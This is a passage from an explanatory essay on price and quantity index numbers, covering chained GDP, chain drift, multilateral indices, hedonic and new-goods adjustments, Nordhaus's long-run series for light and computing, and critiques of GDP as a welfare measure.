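Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, explains the problem with an economy that produces only computers and oranges. Computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output stays the same. Computers get cheaper relative to oranges, and consumers always spend half their income on each. If each product is worth 100 in year 0, the two methods give these results:

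| Year | Computers at year-0 prices | Oranges at year-0 prices | Fixed-weight GDP | Growth on previous year | Chained Fisher GDP | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | | 200 | |
| 5 | 161 | 100 | 261 | 5.9% | 254 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 259 | 100 | 359 | 7.0% | 322 | 4.9% |
| 15 | 418 | 100 | 518 | 7.9% | 409 | 4.9% |

Fixed-weight growth rises every year toward 10%, eventually giving oranges almost no weight even though people still spend half their money on them. Chained growth stays at 4.9%, because each link uses the prices of its own two years.

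Moving the base year forward corrects recent growth but makes growth in earlier decades less accurate, because the new prices are further from the ones people paid at the time. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis used to move the base year every five years, and each time it had to revise published growth rates. *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* (Landefeld and Parker, 1997) calls this the "rewriting of economic history". Its example is the cuts in US defence spending after the Second World War. Recent prices for defence equipment were much higher than postwar ones, so using them exaggerated the fall in GDP.

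In 1996 the Bureau switched to a chained Fisher index with annual links. Whelan supports the change partly because of the revisions, but he also questions why anyone should care what 1998's output would have been worth at 1992 prices, since people would never have bought so many computers at those prices. His reasoning matches the economic approach, in which a price shows what a good is worth to buyers only in the situation in which they chose it.

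### Why the parts no longer add up

In year 15 of the example, real computer output is 418 and real GDP is 409, so one industry appears to be larger than the whole economy. Both numbers are correct. The 418 is what that year's computers would have cost at year-0 prices. The 409 is the starting value of 200 compounded at fifteen annual growth rates, each based on different prices, so it is not the cost of anything at a single set of prices.

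Fixed-weight GDP is additive, so real consumption, investment, government spending and net exports sum to the total. Chained GDP is additive only in its reference year, when the Bureau sets every real series equal to its money value. In other years, the sum of the components can differ greatly from the published aggregate. With 1992 as the reference year, Whelan added up the 24 components of real equipment investment and got a total 15% above the published aggregate for 1998 and 46% above it for 1960.

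Subtracting a component from chained real GDP can give a misleading growth rate. Real GDP grew by 3.8% a year over 1996–98. Subtracting real computer output leaves growth of only 2.1%, which suggests that computers contributed 1.7 percentage points a year, almost half of the growth. The correct method is to build a new chained index without computers. That index grew by 3.2% a year, so computers contributed 0.6 percentage points.

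Shares calculated from real values have the same problem. Dividing real investment in information-processing equipment by real equipment investment gives a share that rose from 7% in 1970 to 50% in 1998, while the share of money actually spent rose from 22% to 34%. Whelan and Jones both recommend using money values for questions about shares, because the resulting shares always sum to 100%. For questions about growth, the Bureau publishes how many percentage points each component contributed in each period, and these contributions add up to total growth.

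Chaining therefore gives better growth rates, such as the 3.8% for real GDP, but makes the levels harder to use. Subtracting one component from chained real GDP doesn't give the total of the others.

### The circularity test

A chained index raises a question that does not come up with only two periods. Going from year 0 to year 2 through year 1 should give the same answer as comparing the two years directly:

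P(0→2) = P(0→1) × P(1→2)

This is the circularity test, which the Laspeyres, Paasche, Fisher and Törnqvist indices all fail. Konüs and Byushgens showed in 1926 how few formulas can pass it along with two other tests that seem harmless. The identity test requires the index to equal 1 whenever no price has changed between the two periods, whatever people bought. The commensurability test requires the index to stay the same when a good is measured in different units.

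Diewert and Shimizu set out most of the proof. Let g(t) be the index from a fixed period 0 to period t. Circularity gives P(1→2) = g(2) / g(1). If periods 1 and 2 have the same prices, the identity test requires this ratio to be 1, so g must be the same in both periods even if people bought different things. So g depends only on prices, not on what people bought, and the index has the form c(p₂) / c(p₁), where c(p) is the price level at prices p.

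If the unit for bread changes from kilograms to tonnes, the price of bread goes up a thousandfold in both periods, but the index must stay the same. Multiplying the bread price by 1,000 must therefore multiply c by a fixed factor, whatever the other prices are. Only powers of the prices behave this way, so c must be a product such as p(bread)^α × p(phones)^β. If the index must also double when all later prices double, and rise when any later price rises, the exponents are positive and add up to 1. The index is then a geometric mean of the price ratios with constant weights.

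The Jevons index, the equally weighted geometric mean of price ratios, would still count bread and phones equally even if households later spent 95% of their money on phones.

Irving Fisher knew that the circularity test led to constant weights, and he concluded that the test was wrong. In a passage that Diewert and Shimizu quote, he wrote that "constant weighting is not theoretically correct". Comparing 1913 with 1914 requires different weights from comparing 1913 with 1915, just as comparing the United States with England requires different weights from comparing it with France. On this view, comparisons among the three years need not be exactly consistent with each other.

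The last step of the proof relies on the commensurability test, which Samuelson and Swamy object to. An index that always prices the same annual basket passes the identity test, and it passes the circularity test because the basket's cost in the middle period cancels out. It also passes the commensurability test if the statistician converts the basket's quantities to the new units along with the prices. This index isn't a geometric mean, so on that reading of the test, the geometric mean isn't the only possibility.

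The theorem still requires c to be the same function in every period. That function could use constant weights or a constant basket, or it could be the cost of one standard of living to a household whose tastes are homothetic and never change. Circularity is possible if the weights, the basket or the tastes stay fixed, but statisticians chain indices because purchases keep changing.

### Making the links shorter

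If long gaps between periods cause problems, an obvious remedy is to use shorter ones. In a shorter period, prices and purchases have less time to change, so Laspeyres and Paasche give closer answers for each link. With infinitely short links and smooth changes, they coincide and nobody has to choose a basket. The result is the Divisia index, which a glossary from the Brookings Institution (2018) describes as a theoretical index measured in continuous time. At each instant, its growth rate is the average of the growth rates of individual prices, weighted by current shares of spending:

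d ln P = Σ s d ln p

The change between two dates is the sum of these small changes along the way. Real data arrive monthly or yearly, so a chained index can only approximate the path with a series of short segments. Balk and colleagues see this as some justification for chaining, because a direct comparison of the first and last periods ignores everything in between.

However, the sum depends on the path as well as on where it starts and ends. Suppose the price of detergent halves while detergent makes up 70% of spending, then doubles while it makes up 30%, and no other price changes. Then ln P = 0.7 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 2 = −0.277, so the index is 0.758, a fall of 24%, even though every price is back where it began.

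The path makes no difference if the spending shares always come from one household with fixed, homothetic preferences. Each small change in the index is then a small change in ln c, where c is the household's cost of living, so the changes add up to the difference between the final and initial values of ln c. Such a household would spend the same share on detergent at a given price whether the price was falling or rising. The detergent buyers can't have such preferences, because their share at a given price depends on which way the price is moving.

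### Chain drift

Chain drift is movement in a chained index that remains after all prices and quantities have returned to where they began. Supermarket sales are a common cause. For example, a shop that sells detergent and milk halves the price of detergent in February, and customers stock up. In March the price is back to normal, but people still have detergent at home and buy very little. By April their purchases are back to normal too.

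| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent price | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Detergent quantity | 10 | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| Milk price | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Milk quantity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fisher index, directly against January | 1 | 0.661 | 1 | 1 |
| Chained Fisher index | 1 | 0.661 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

Everything in April is the same as in January, but the chained index is 9.5% lower. With one such sale every quarter, the index would fall by a third each year even though normal prices stayed the same.

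The Laspeyres and Paasche parts of each Fisher link show why. From January to February, the cost of the January basket falls from 20 to 15, a ratio of 0.75, and the cost of the February basket falls from 60 to 35. From February to March, the February basket rises back from 35 to 60, and the March basket rises from 11 to 12, a ratio of 1.091. The two changes in the February basket cancel, so the product of the two links is √(0.75 × 1.091) = 0.905. The fall in the detergent price counts for much more than the rise because the January basket contains plenty of detergent and the March basket almost none. No price changes from March to April, so the last link is 1 and the chained index stays at 0.905.

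If customers had gone straight back to buying 10 units in March, the cost of the last basket would have risen from 15 to 20 and the index would have returned to 1. Drift can also go upwards. If customers had been slow to notice the sale, buying 10 units in February as usual and then 20 in March, the chained index would have ended at 1.061.

Using a different two-period formula doesn't help. The chained Törnqvist index ends at 0.891 and the chained Laspeyres at 1.286. A fivefold jump in sales is plausible. Diewert and Shimizu mention a detergent in the Netherlands whose sales rose about a thousandfold when a shop halved its price.

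### Drift in supermarket data

Scanner data, the records that shops and households create by scanning barcodes, seemed ideal for chaining because they include quantities as well as prices, often week by week. *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes* (Ivancic, Diewert and Fox, 2009) tried chaining on 19 categories of groceries, using 65 weeks of records from more than 100 stores in an Australian city.

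The results were most extreme for toilet paper. When the same product in different stores was treated as different products, a chained Laspeyres index showed prices rising by 6.7% over the whole period with quarterly links and by 11,855% with weekly links. The chained Fisher index did much better but was still unreliable. It rose by 0.4% with quarterly links, but fell by 1.4% with monthly links and by 20.1% with weekly links. Direct Fisher comparisons of the first and last weeks, averaged over all 19 categories, showed a rise of about 2%.

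Shorter links therefore made the results worse, contrary to the Divisia argument. That argument depends on prices and purchases changing smoothly, but a week with a sale can resemble an ordinary week a year earlier more than the week before it.

Fox and colleagues found the same problem in a much larger British dataset, which covers 178 categories and more than 300 million transactions. A Törnqvist index with monthly links showed prices falling by 16% between 2012 and 2019. It showed falls of more than 50% in ten categories and rises of more than 20% in nine others. A multilateral index, which compares all the months jointly, showed an overall rise of 2.5%.

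They measured drift as the gap between these two indices. A multilateral index cannot drift within the period it covers, but it could still be wrong. The fixed-base Törnqvist index, which involves no chaining, ended within about a percentage point of it, which is better evidence that it is correct. The fixed-base index covers only products on sale throughout, so it could have its own bias, but a 16% fall in grocery prices over those years is implausible.

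Fox and colleagues also tried linking each month to the earlier month with the most similar relative prices, instead of to the previous month. This helped only a little, reducing the typical gap with the multilateral index from 0.13 to 0.09 percentage points a month.

Chained GDP is less vulnerable to this problem because its links are annual and its components are broad, so a sale in February and the empty shelves of March are counted in the same yearly total. Diewert and Shimizu think that chained superlative indices work well for such data. Balk generally prefers chaining to direct comparison, as long as prices and quantities don't bounce up and down.

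### Comparing all periods at once

Economists have always had to deal with circularity when comparing price levels between countries. Countries have no natural order in which to chain them, and a comparison of France with Japan should not depend on whether it goes through Germany or Brazil. Economists therefore use multilateral methods, which combine the data from all the countries. Ivancic and colleagues proposed applying these methods over time by treating months as if they were countries.

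They used GEKS, a method named after Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc. It takes each month in turn as the base and calculates a Fisher index from that base to every other month. A month's price level is the geometric mean of all its indices, one from each base. Comparisons between months are ratios of these levels, so going through a third month can't change the result.

In the detergent example, the Fisher indices to April from January, February, March and April are 1, 1.512, 1 and 1. The four indices to January are the same, so January and April have the same level and the drift is gone. The full series from January to April is 1, 0.678, 0.975 and 1.

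GEKS fails the identity test here, since the March figure shows a change from January even though every price is the same. The direct comparison of January with March gives 1, but GEKS averages it with an indirect comparison through February, which is affected by the empty shelves. Konüs and Byushgens's result makes something like this unavoidable, because GEKS can't be circular, let purchases influence the weights and also pass the identity test.

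GEKS also depends on how many products each pair of months has in common. When products come and go quickly, two distant months may share only a few, and a Fisher index based on those few can distort the average. Diewert and Shimizu tentatively recommend GEKS when turnover is low. When turnover is high and the products are close substitutes, they suggest a regression that treats each price as the month's price level multiplied by a quality factor for the product, with products weighted by their share of spending. The regression estimates all the levels and factors together, much as a stitched scale estimates AI models and benchmarks together, although a stitched scale has no spending shares to use as weights. Products can be missing in some months as long as the months overlap enough. The regression fits exactly only if products are perfect substitutes or if their shares of spending never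 change, and neither is very realistic.

### Adding a month without revising the past

A multilateral index uses every month's data to calculate every month's level, so new data change old results. Economists call this the extension problem. In the detergent example, a statistician who ran GEKS in March and again in April would get different figures for February and March:

| | January | February | March | April |
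|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEKS calculated in March | 1 | 0.684 | 0.967 | |
| GEKS calculated in April | 1 | 0.678 | 0.975 | 1 |

Statistical agencies generally do not revise a published consumer price index except to correct a serious error, partly because pensions and contracts depend on it. They therefore need a way to add each new month's figure without changing the earlier ones.

The usual solution is a rolling window. The agency calculates GEKS for a fixed number of months, and when a new month arrives, it drops the oldest one and recalculates. It then links the new window to the published series through a month that the old and new windows share. Ivancic and colleagues proposed using the most recent shared month, so that the April index is the published March index multiplied by the change from March to April in the new window. Other economists prefer the oldest shared month or one in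 the middle. The mean splice takes the geometric mean of the results from every possible link.

With three-month windows, all of these methods bring the April index in the example back to exactly 1, because each window happens to cover a whole sales cycle. Real sales are less regular, and splicing is a form of chaining, so some drift returns. An agency could keep old months by letting the window grow indefinitely, but Diewert and Shimizu warn that the calculations would become burdensome and that the method would not allow for gradual changes in taste. They consider the choice of method unsettled.

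Fox and colleagues tested the options by comparing spliced indices with the same index calculated over all 96 months at once. The spliced indices drifted much less than ordinary chained ones. The Törnqvist version of GEKS with a 25-month window did comparatively well, and the choice of splice made little difference to it. Fox and colleagues still favour the mean splice because one unusual month affects it less. The remaining drift was worst in categories where products entered and left the market fastest.

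## How is a new product compared with the one it replaces?

Each link in a chained index covers only the products on sale in both of its periods. A price index that follows only such products is called a matched-model index. Because it compares identical products, a change in quality can't explain why a box of cereal costs 5% more than last month. The comparison becomes difficult when a better product arrives and people buy that instead.

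### What a matched-model index misses

Suppose a company sells two computer chips, A and B. In year 2 it releases C and D, each twice as fast as one of the old chips and sold at that chip's price. It doesn't change the prices of A and B.

| Chip | Speed | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Price per unit of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| C | 2 | not on sale | 100 | 50 |
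| D | 4 | not on sale | 200 | 50 |

The matched-model index covers only A and B, so it shows no change in prices, even though anyone buying a new chip pays half as much for the same speed as a year earlier. In year 3 the index can include C and D, but it counts only their price changes after launch, so it never shows the halving.

If the company had cut the price of A to 50 and B to 100 to keep them competitive, the matched-model index would have shown the full 50% fall. The method can therefore work well even for products that improve quickly, as long as sellers reprice the old ones. It can also understate inflation by missing a price increase that a company introduces with a new model.

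*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) shows that Intel became less likely to cut the list prices of its desktop microprocessors after launch. Intel cut the list price of every chip launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year. It did the same for about 60% of chips launched between 2004 and 2009, and about 20% of those launched between 2010 and 2012. Outsiders don't know whether Intel really charged the same price for older chips or gave large customers discounts that never appeared on the lists.

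The US producer price index, which tracks the prices that producers receive, uses matched models. Its microprocessor component fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne and colleagues reproduced this slowdown using only Intel's list prices. But the average launch price of new chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of a slowdown at the end. Because the new chips were faster than the ones they replaced, the price of a given level of performance must have fallen by more than that.

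### Hedonic regression

To find out how much faster, economists estimate what a product of constant quality would have cost in each period. A hedonic index does this by regressing price on measured product characteristics. Diewert and Shimizu trace the term "hedonic regression" to a 1939 paper by Court. A common version is:

ln pᵢₜ = α + Σ βₖxₖᵢ + Σ δₜDₜ + εᵢₜ

Here pᵢₜ is the price of product i in period t, and the x's are its characteristics, such as speed and memory, often in logarithms. Each β describes how price varies with one characteristic among products on sale at the same time. D is 1 for prices from period t and 0 for all others, so the period effect δₜ measures how much prices differ between period t and the starting period for products with the same characteristics. The price index for period t is exp(δₜ), and ε is the unexplained remainder.

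This example uses chips A and B from year 1 and chips C and D from year 2. In both years, doubling the speed doubles the price, so the coefficient on the logarithm of speed is 1. At any given speed, the year-2 price is half the year-1 price. The period effect is therefore ln 0.5 = −0.693, and the index is 0.5.

If the statistician also includes the year-2 prices of A and B and counts every chip equally, the coefficient on speed drops to 0.6 and the index becomes 0.81, a fall of only 19%. But few people would pay 200 for B when C is just as fast and costs 100, so a regression weighted by sales would give such prices little influence. Byrne and colleagues had no sales figures for individual chips, so in their preferred index they used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip.

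They also let the value of performance change over time by running a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years and chaining the results. The period effects were −0.981 for 2000–2001 and −0.318 for 2001–2002, which correspond to price ratios of 0.375 and 0.728. An index that starts at 100 therefore falls to 37.5 and then to 27.3, before a small statistical correction.

### Clock speed and performance

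The accuracy of a hedonic index depends on the characteristics it includes. Byrne and colleagues measured quality by how fast each chip completed a set of standard computing tasks, using scores from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation. They could match 177 of Intel's desktop chips to a score. For comparison, they ran the regressions again with seven technical characteristics, including clock speed, the number of processing cores and the amount of cache memory.

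| Average annual price change | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic index, SPEC performance | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic index, technical characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

Both hedonic indices in the table use only early prices. Over the four years from 2009 to 2013, a fall of 42% a year compounds to a total fall of 89%, and a fall of 6% a year compounds to 22%.

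The hedonic indices diverge after 2004 because chips had begun to overheat. Intel could no longer raise the clock speed, so it put several cores on each chip and improved their design. SPEC performance kept rising, by 29% a year. The second regression included the number of cores, but the quality it implied rose very slowly after 2004 and stopped rising after 2010, much like clock speed.

The technical characteristics fit prices better than the SPEC score did, explaining about 70% of the variation against about 45%. But they can explain why one chip costs more than another in the same year and still miss most of the improvement between years. The argument for the SPEC index depends on outside evidence that chips were getting better, which the falling launch prices support.

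When SPEC replaced its tests in 2006, Byrne and colleagues used only one version of the tests in each regression and chained the resulting price changes, so they didn't have to convert old scores into new ones. The regression's coefficients adjust for the units of the score, which makes the price changes comparable across the two versions. A stitched scale for AI models has to link the scores themselves.

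### A schedule of prices

Buyers and sellers together determine how price varies with quality, as Sherwin Rosen explained in 1974. A hedonic index describes that relationship, so its coefficients reflect production costs and market power as well as what buyers think a characteristic is worth. In the microprocessor regressions, a chip with 10% higher performance cost about 9% more in 2001–2002 and about 46% more in 2004–2005. Buyers' tastes are unlikely to have changed that much in three years.

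Such a schedule does give an upper bound on the change in the cost of living. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which applies hedonic methods to AI services, cites a 2003 result by Ariel Pakes that a hedonic index provides this bound but doesn't measure the change itself. The reasoning resembles Konüs's argument about the Laspeyres index. Someone who paid 200 for chip B in year 1 can get the same speed for 100 in year 2, and might do better by spending the 100 on something else. The cost of being as well off as before has therefore fallen by at least half, but the schedule doesn't show how much further it has fallen.

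The argument requires that people can buy the old quality at the price on the schedule. Suppose the company withdraws A and B in year 2. The schedule implies that a chip with a speed of 1 should now cost 50, but nobody sells one. A buyer who was content with A has to pay 100 for C, and gains nothing unless they value the extra speed.

### Goods with no predecessor

Hedonic methods treat a new product as a new combination of familiar characteristics. This works for computer chips but not for many other goods. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, found it hard to see how to describe a breakfast cereal this way, and recalled a failed attempt to explain choices among French champagnes by their bubble content.

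John Hicks had proposed another solution in 1940. People buy none of a product before it exists, so economists can assign it a reservation price for that period, which is the lowest price at which nobody would have wanted any. The launch then counts as a price cut from the reservation price to the actual one. A matched-model index leaves out this cut because it includes the product only after launch.

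Hausman applied the idea to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989 when it already sold two other kinds of Cheerios. He used weekly supermarket sales and prices in seven US metropolitan areas from January 1990 to August 1992. He estimated demand in three stages: how much people spend on cereal, how they divide that spending among adult, child and family cereals, and which brand they choose within each group. From this he estimated a reservation price of $7.14 a pound, about twice the actual price of $3.48, and a gain to consumers of about $78 million a year, or 31 cents per American.

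No shop in the data charged close to $7.14, so the estimate depends on extending the demand curve beyond the prices people faced. Extending it as a straight line from the average price gave about $5.55 to $5.94, which Hausman regards as a lower bound. The choice of demand model matters even more. Economists often use a model in which every product competes equally with every other, so Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios compete no more with Honey-Nut Cheerios than with Shredded Wheat. With that model, the reservation price was infinite and the gain to consumers was about three times as large.

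From this one brand, Hausman estimated that the official price index for cereal might be about 25% too high. Brands introduced in the previous ten years made up about a quarter of cereal consumption, and he assumed that their reservation prices were also about twice their actual prices. The 25% error would therefore have built up over a decade, at a little over 2% a year. The estimate values every box at its reservation price, as a Paasche index would, although only the keenest buyer would have paid that much. With a straight demand curve, the average gain per box is half the difference between the reservation price and the actual price, so the error would be about 12%. Hausman, who calls the calculation rough, instead adjusted for the fact that a company with a new brand can charge more for its existing ones, because some of the customers it drives away will switch to the new brand. This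 reduced his estimate from 25% to about 20%.

Timothy Bresnahan of Stanford raised a more serious problem in a comment published with the paper. To estimate how buyers respond to price, Hausman needed price changes that came from costs and not from shifts in demand. He used a brand's prices in other cities as a guide to its costs, which are largely national. This works only if demand doesn't rise and fall in all the cities together, but a successful national advertising campaign can raise both sales and prices everywhere. Buyers then appear less sensitive to price than they are, and the estimated reservation price is too high. Hausman also argued that supermarkets may not adjust their prices to demand from week to week, but Bresnahan doubted that shops would be unaware of a national campaign in advance. Bresnahan accepted that Hausman's demand model was flexible enough not to have produced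 the result by itself. They disagreed about what caused the price changes, and more data of the same kind would not settle that.

### The Boskin Commission

In 1995 the US Senate Finance Committee asked five economists, led by Michael Boskin, how far the consumer price index was from a true cost-of-living index. Drawing on existing studies and its members' judgement, the Boskin Commission (1996) concluded that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Quality change and new products accounted for 0.6 points of the overstatement. Most of the rest came from the index's failure to account for people switching to cheaper goods and shops.

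Social Security pensions and many other federal payments rise with the index, so a small annual error becomes expensive. If the index shows 3% inflation a year when the true figure is 1.9%, it will be about 14% too high after twelve years. Boskin and the other commissioners calculated that the excess would add more than $1 trillion to the national debt over a dozen years.

The estimate describes the index as it was in 1996. According to GAO's *Consumer Price Index*, a report by Congress's auditors, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made seven changes to its methods between December 1996 and June 1999. The 0.6-point figure is also less certain than the part due to switching between goods. Statisticians can calculate that part from prices and quantities, but the effect of new products depends on estimates like Hausman's.

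### The price of light

Sometimes economists can avoid both hedonic regressions and reservation prices by directly measuring what a product does for its user. The economist William Nordhaus did this for lighting in a 1996 study. A conventional index tracks the prices of goods such as candles, kerosene and electricity, but Nordhaus calculated the price of light itself, per lumen-hour, from the cost and efficiency of each kind of lamp. A thousand lumen-hours cost about 40 US cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992. Nordhaus estimated that a conventional index would have risen three- to fivefold over the same period, which would overstate the 1992 price of light relative to 1800 by a factor of about a thousand or more.

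A lumen is the same unit whether the light comes from a candle or a fluorescent tube. Lumens don't measure colour, smell or the risk of fire, but they give the main service a physical unit that never needs replacing.

### Linking a century and a half of computers

Computing is harder because the tasks change. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, assembled data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and compared them with a person working by hand. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80 has roughly one unit of computing power. As the machines changed, so did the benchmarks:

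| Approximate period | What the benchmark measured |
|---|---|
| Until 1944 | Time taken to add numbers |
| 1940s to 1970s | Formulas combining calculation time with memory and word length (the number of digits handled at once) |
| 1944 to the 1980s | Millions of instructions per second |
| From 1984 | Time taken to run sets of programs, such as the SPEC tests |

One of the formulas, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows what such a benchmark involves:

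power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

Moravec's measure divides the amount of information each operation handles by the average time per operation. The average assumes seven additions for every multiplication, a mix that Moravec chose and that no market price supports.

To link two benchmarks, Nordhaus used machines with known ratings on both. By convention, a computer called the VAX 11-780 has a speed of one million instructions per second, and Nordhaus rates it at about 150 million times the power of manual calculation. A machine ten times as fast as the VAX on a later benchmark therefore gets a rating of 1.5 billion. This method assumes that the conversion factor between two benchmarks is the same whichever machine is used to link them. Nordhaus describes the modern benchmarks as essentially multiples of one another.

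The overlaps between benchmarks only partly support this, because two benchmarks can rank machines very similarly and still give different rates of progress. Nordhaus and Eric Weese compared two sets of tests for personal computers, SYSmark98 and WorldBench, on the same 30 machines. The logarithms of the scores had a correlation of 0.96, but over eleven months performance per dollar improved at an annual rate of 38% on one and 24% on the other. All growth rates from this study are logarithmic. The period was short and both rates are imprecise, but the choice of machines can't explain the gap. From 1992 to 2002, the annual rate was 52% on WorldBench and 62% on Nordhaus's own series, although the two used different machines. Over ten years, these rates give a 180-fold and a 490-fold improvement.

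The early links are also uncertain, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. Many early machines couldn't multiply, so Nordhaus assumed that their users added repeatedly. The operator's skill also matters. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. The champion's speed implies about 4.5 times the power of manual calculation, but Japanese licensing exams suggest that an ordinary abacus user was only about 10% faster than someone working by hand.

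Errors could accumulate over so many links, as they do in a chained price index. Nordhaus tested for this by giving a modern computer the clerk's old task. A 1.7 GHz Dell performed a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. From these times, Moravec's formula gives the Dell 4.7 × 10¹¹ times the power of manual calculation, while the chained index gives 4.1 × 10¹¹. The two figures are close despite the many changes of benchmark. However, the test covers only arithmetic, so it can't show whether the chain correctly weights anything a clerk could not do.

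The test was possible because computer benchmarks measure speed, which is on a ratio scale and has no maximum. Most AI benchmarks measure the share of correct answers instead, so an old, saturated test can't show how much further a new model has progressed.

### Two trillion times as powerful

Nordhaus estimates that between 1850 and 2006 computing power rose by a factor of about 2 trillion and the price of a calculation, adjusted for general inflation, fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. Almost all of this change happened after 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as powerful as a skilled clerk. Coyle and Hampton (2023) find that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly since, though more slowly from the mid-2010s.

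These figures come from index numbers without economic weights. Nordhaus would ideally have used a chained Törnqvist index of computing tasks, weighted by spending on each, but there are hardly any data on which tasks people ran or how much they valued them. The closest approach weighted each instruction by how often computer centres used it. Most later benchmarks take a geometric mean with equal weights, so quark physics counts as much as word processing. Nordhaus concludes that without proper weights we cannot know whether updating the tasks makes the index more accurate.

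The likely direction of the error is clearer. In 1900, no amount of money could have bought a simulation of quark physics, so its reservation price was in effect unlimited. An index based on today's tasks would therefore show an even larger fall in price than Nordhaus found. Judging by the Dell test, an index based on addition alone would show nearly the same fall as Nordhaus found.

Official price indices for computers fell by roughly 20% to 30% a year relative to other prices, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by 50% or more. Nordhaus gives two reasons for the gap. The official indices measured quality by components instead of performance, and a computer contains much besides computing power. In late 2005, for example, a $218 processor came inside an $809 Dell. But Nordhaus's illustration suggests that removing the extras would change a fall of 45% a year only to 48%, so most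 of the gap must have another cause.

A comparison must also distinguish a product's performance from its value. Nordhaus warns that a trillionfold gain in computing power did not raise economic welfare by nearly as much, because people used the cheaper calculations for increasingly less valuable purposes. The contribution to welfare also depended on how much computing equipment the economy had. Computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000, so the same rate of improvement contributed over twenty times as much to the economy in 2000 as in 1945.

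## What have critics of GDP and of aggregate capital shown?

Real GDP measures production, not welfare. Nordhaus made a similar point when he warned that a trillionfold gain in computing power did not make people a trillion times better off. Critics object that GDP leaves out much of what matters, that market prices are the wrong weights for welfare, and that a single total hides who receives the income. A better index formula would not answer any of these objections. Economists have also argued for decades about whether a country's capital, its stock of machines, buildings and other equipment, is a meaningful quantity.

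### What GDP leaves out

Statisticians have warned against reading such totals as measures of welfare since they first compiled them. *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020) describes how Senator Robert La Follette had the Senate order a report on national income in 1932. The economist Simon Kuznets led the work, and the resulting figures, also published as *National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934), showed that national income had halved in three years. Kuznets cautioned the Senate that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from its national income, and that other definitions of income would give different totals.

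Unpaid work is a large omission from GDP. If two neighbours each look after their own children, their work adds nothing to GDP. If they look after each other's children instead, and each pays the other $20,000 a year, GDP rises by $40,000 for the same amount of childcare. GDP also omits environmental losses. Pumping a barrel of oil adds to GDP, with no deduction for the oil that is no longer in the ground.

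GDP also misses most of what free digital services are worth to their users. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and several colleagues have developed a supplementary measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which includes estimates of consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it. Someone who values a month of a service at $70 and pays $20 gains $50. That is also the least they would accept to go without it for a month, since they would save the $20 fee. The researchers can therefore estimate the surplus by asking people how much they would want to be paid to give the product up.

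Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports the newest results, from surveys of 1,500 to 2,000 Americans: the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States rose from $116 billion in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026. Until March 2026 the growth came mostly from users valuing the tools more highly. After that it came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly, perhaps because late adopters have less use for the tools. The mean valuation is far above the median, so a small group of enthusiasts accounts for much of the total. Few people have had to put a price on a month without AI tools, so the survey answers may not reliably predict what respondents would do.

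National accountants reply that they leave these things out on purpose. Nobody observes a price for a parent's time, and governments use GDP to forecast tax revenue, employment and inflation, which depend on transactions in money. If GDP included a large estimate for housework, it might hardly fall in a recession, because people who lose their jobs do more at home.

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts keeps this boundary. Unpaid household services and the value of free digital services stay outside GDP, although countries can estimate them in separate satellite accounts. The revision treats data as an asset that firms produce and counts the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. That cost reduces net domestic product, which subtracts the assets used up during the year, but not GDP.

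Satellite accounts also have problems. *Counting AI*, from Brookings, cites the economist Diane Coyle's point that existing household accounts value unpaid work by the hours people spend on it. If a machine takes over the ironing, such an account shows less output even though the same ironing gets done.

### Are market prices the right weights?

Some critics object to what GDP already includes, so adding the missing items would not satisfy them. Repairs after a flood, for example, raise GDP although they only restore what people had before. In 1937 Kuznets wanted estimates to leave out items that "represent dis-service rather than service", including all spending on armaments. *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes Coyle's explanation that this idea lost because the president would soon want to know how much the country could produce, and a measure that fell whenever the country built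 more weapons would not show that.

Prices also reflect the distribution of money. A rich person may outbid a poor one for a doctor's time without needing it more. And because prices show value only at the margin, the first litre of water each day counts for no more in GDP than the last.

The main defence of prices is that every alternative requires someone to choose the weights. Kuznets would have judged services by "a more enlightened social philosophy", but people disagree about which philosophy that is, while anyone can check what a haircut costs. A defender can also argue that GDP tracks broader measures of welfare closely enough to be useful, which economists can test.

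In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combined consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality into a single measure of welfare. They imagined a person who will live in some country without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or how long they will live. The measure is how far consumption in the United States would have to fall before this person would be indifferent between a random life there and a random life in, say, France. Its weights come from an assumed utility function, whereas the Human Development Index sets its weights by convention.

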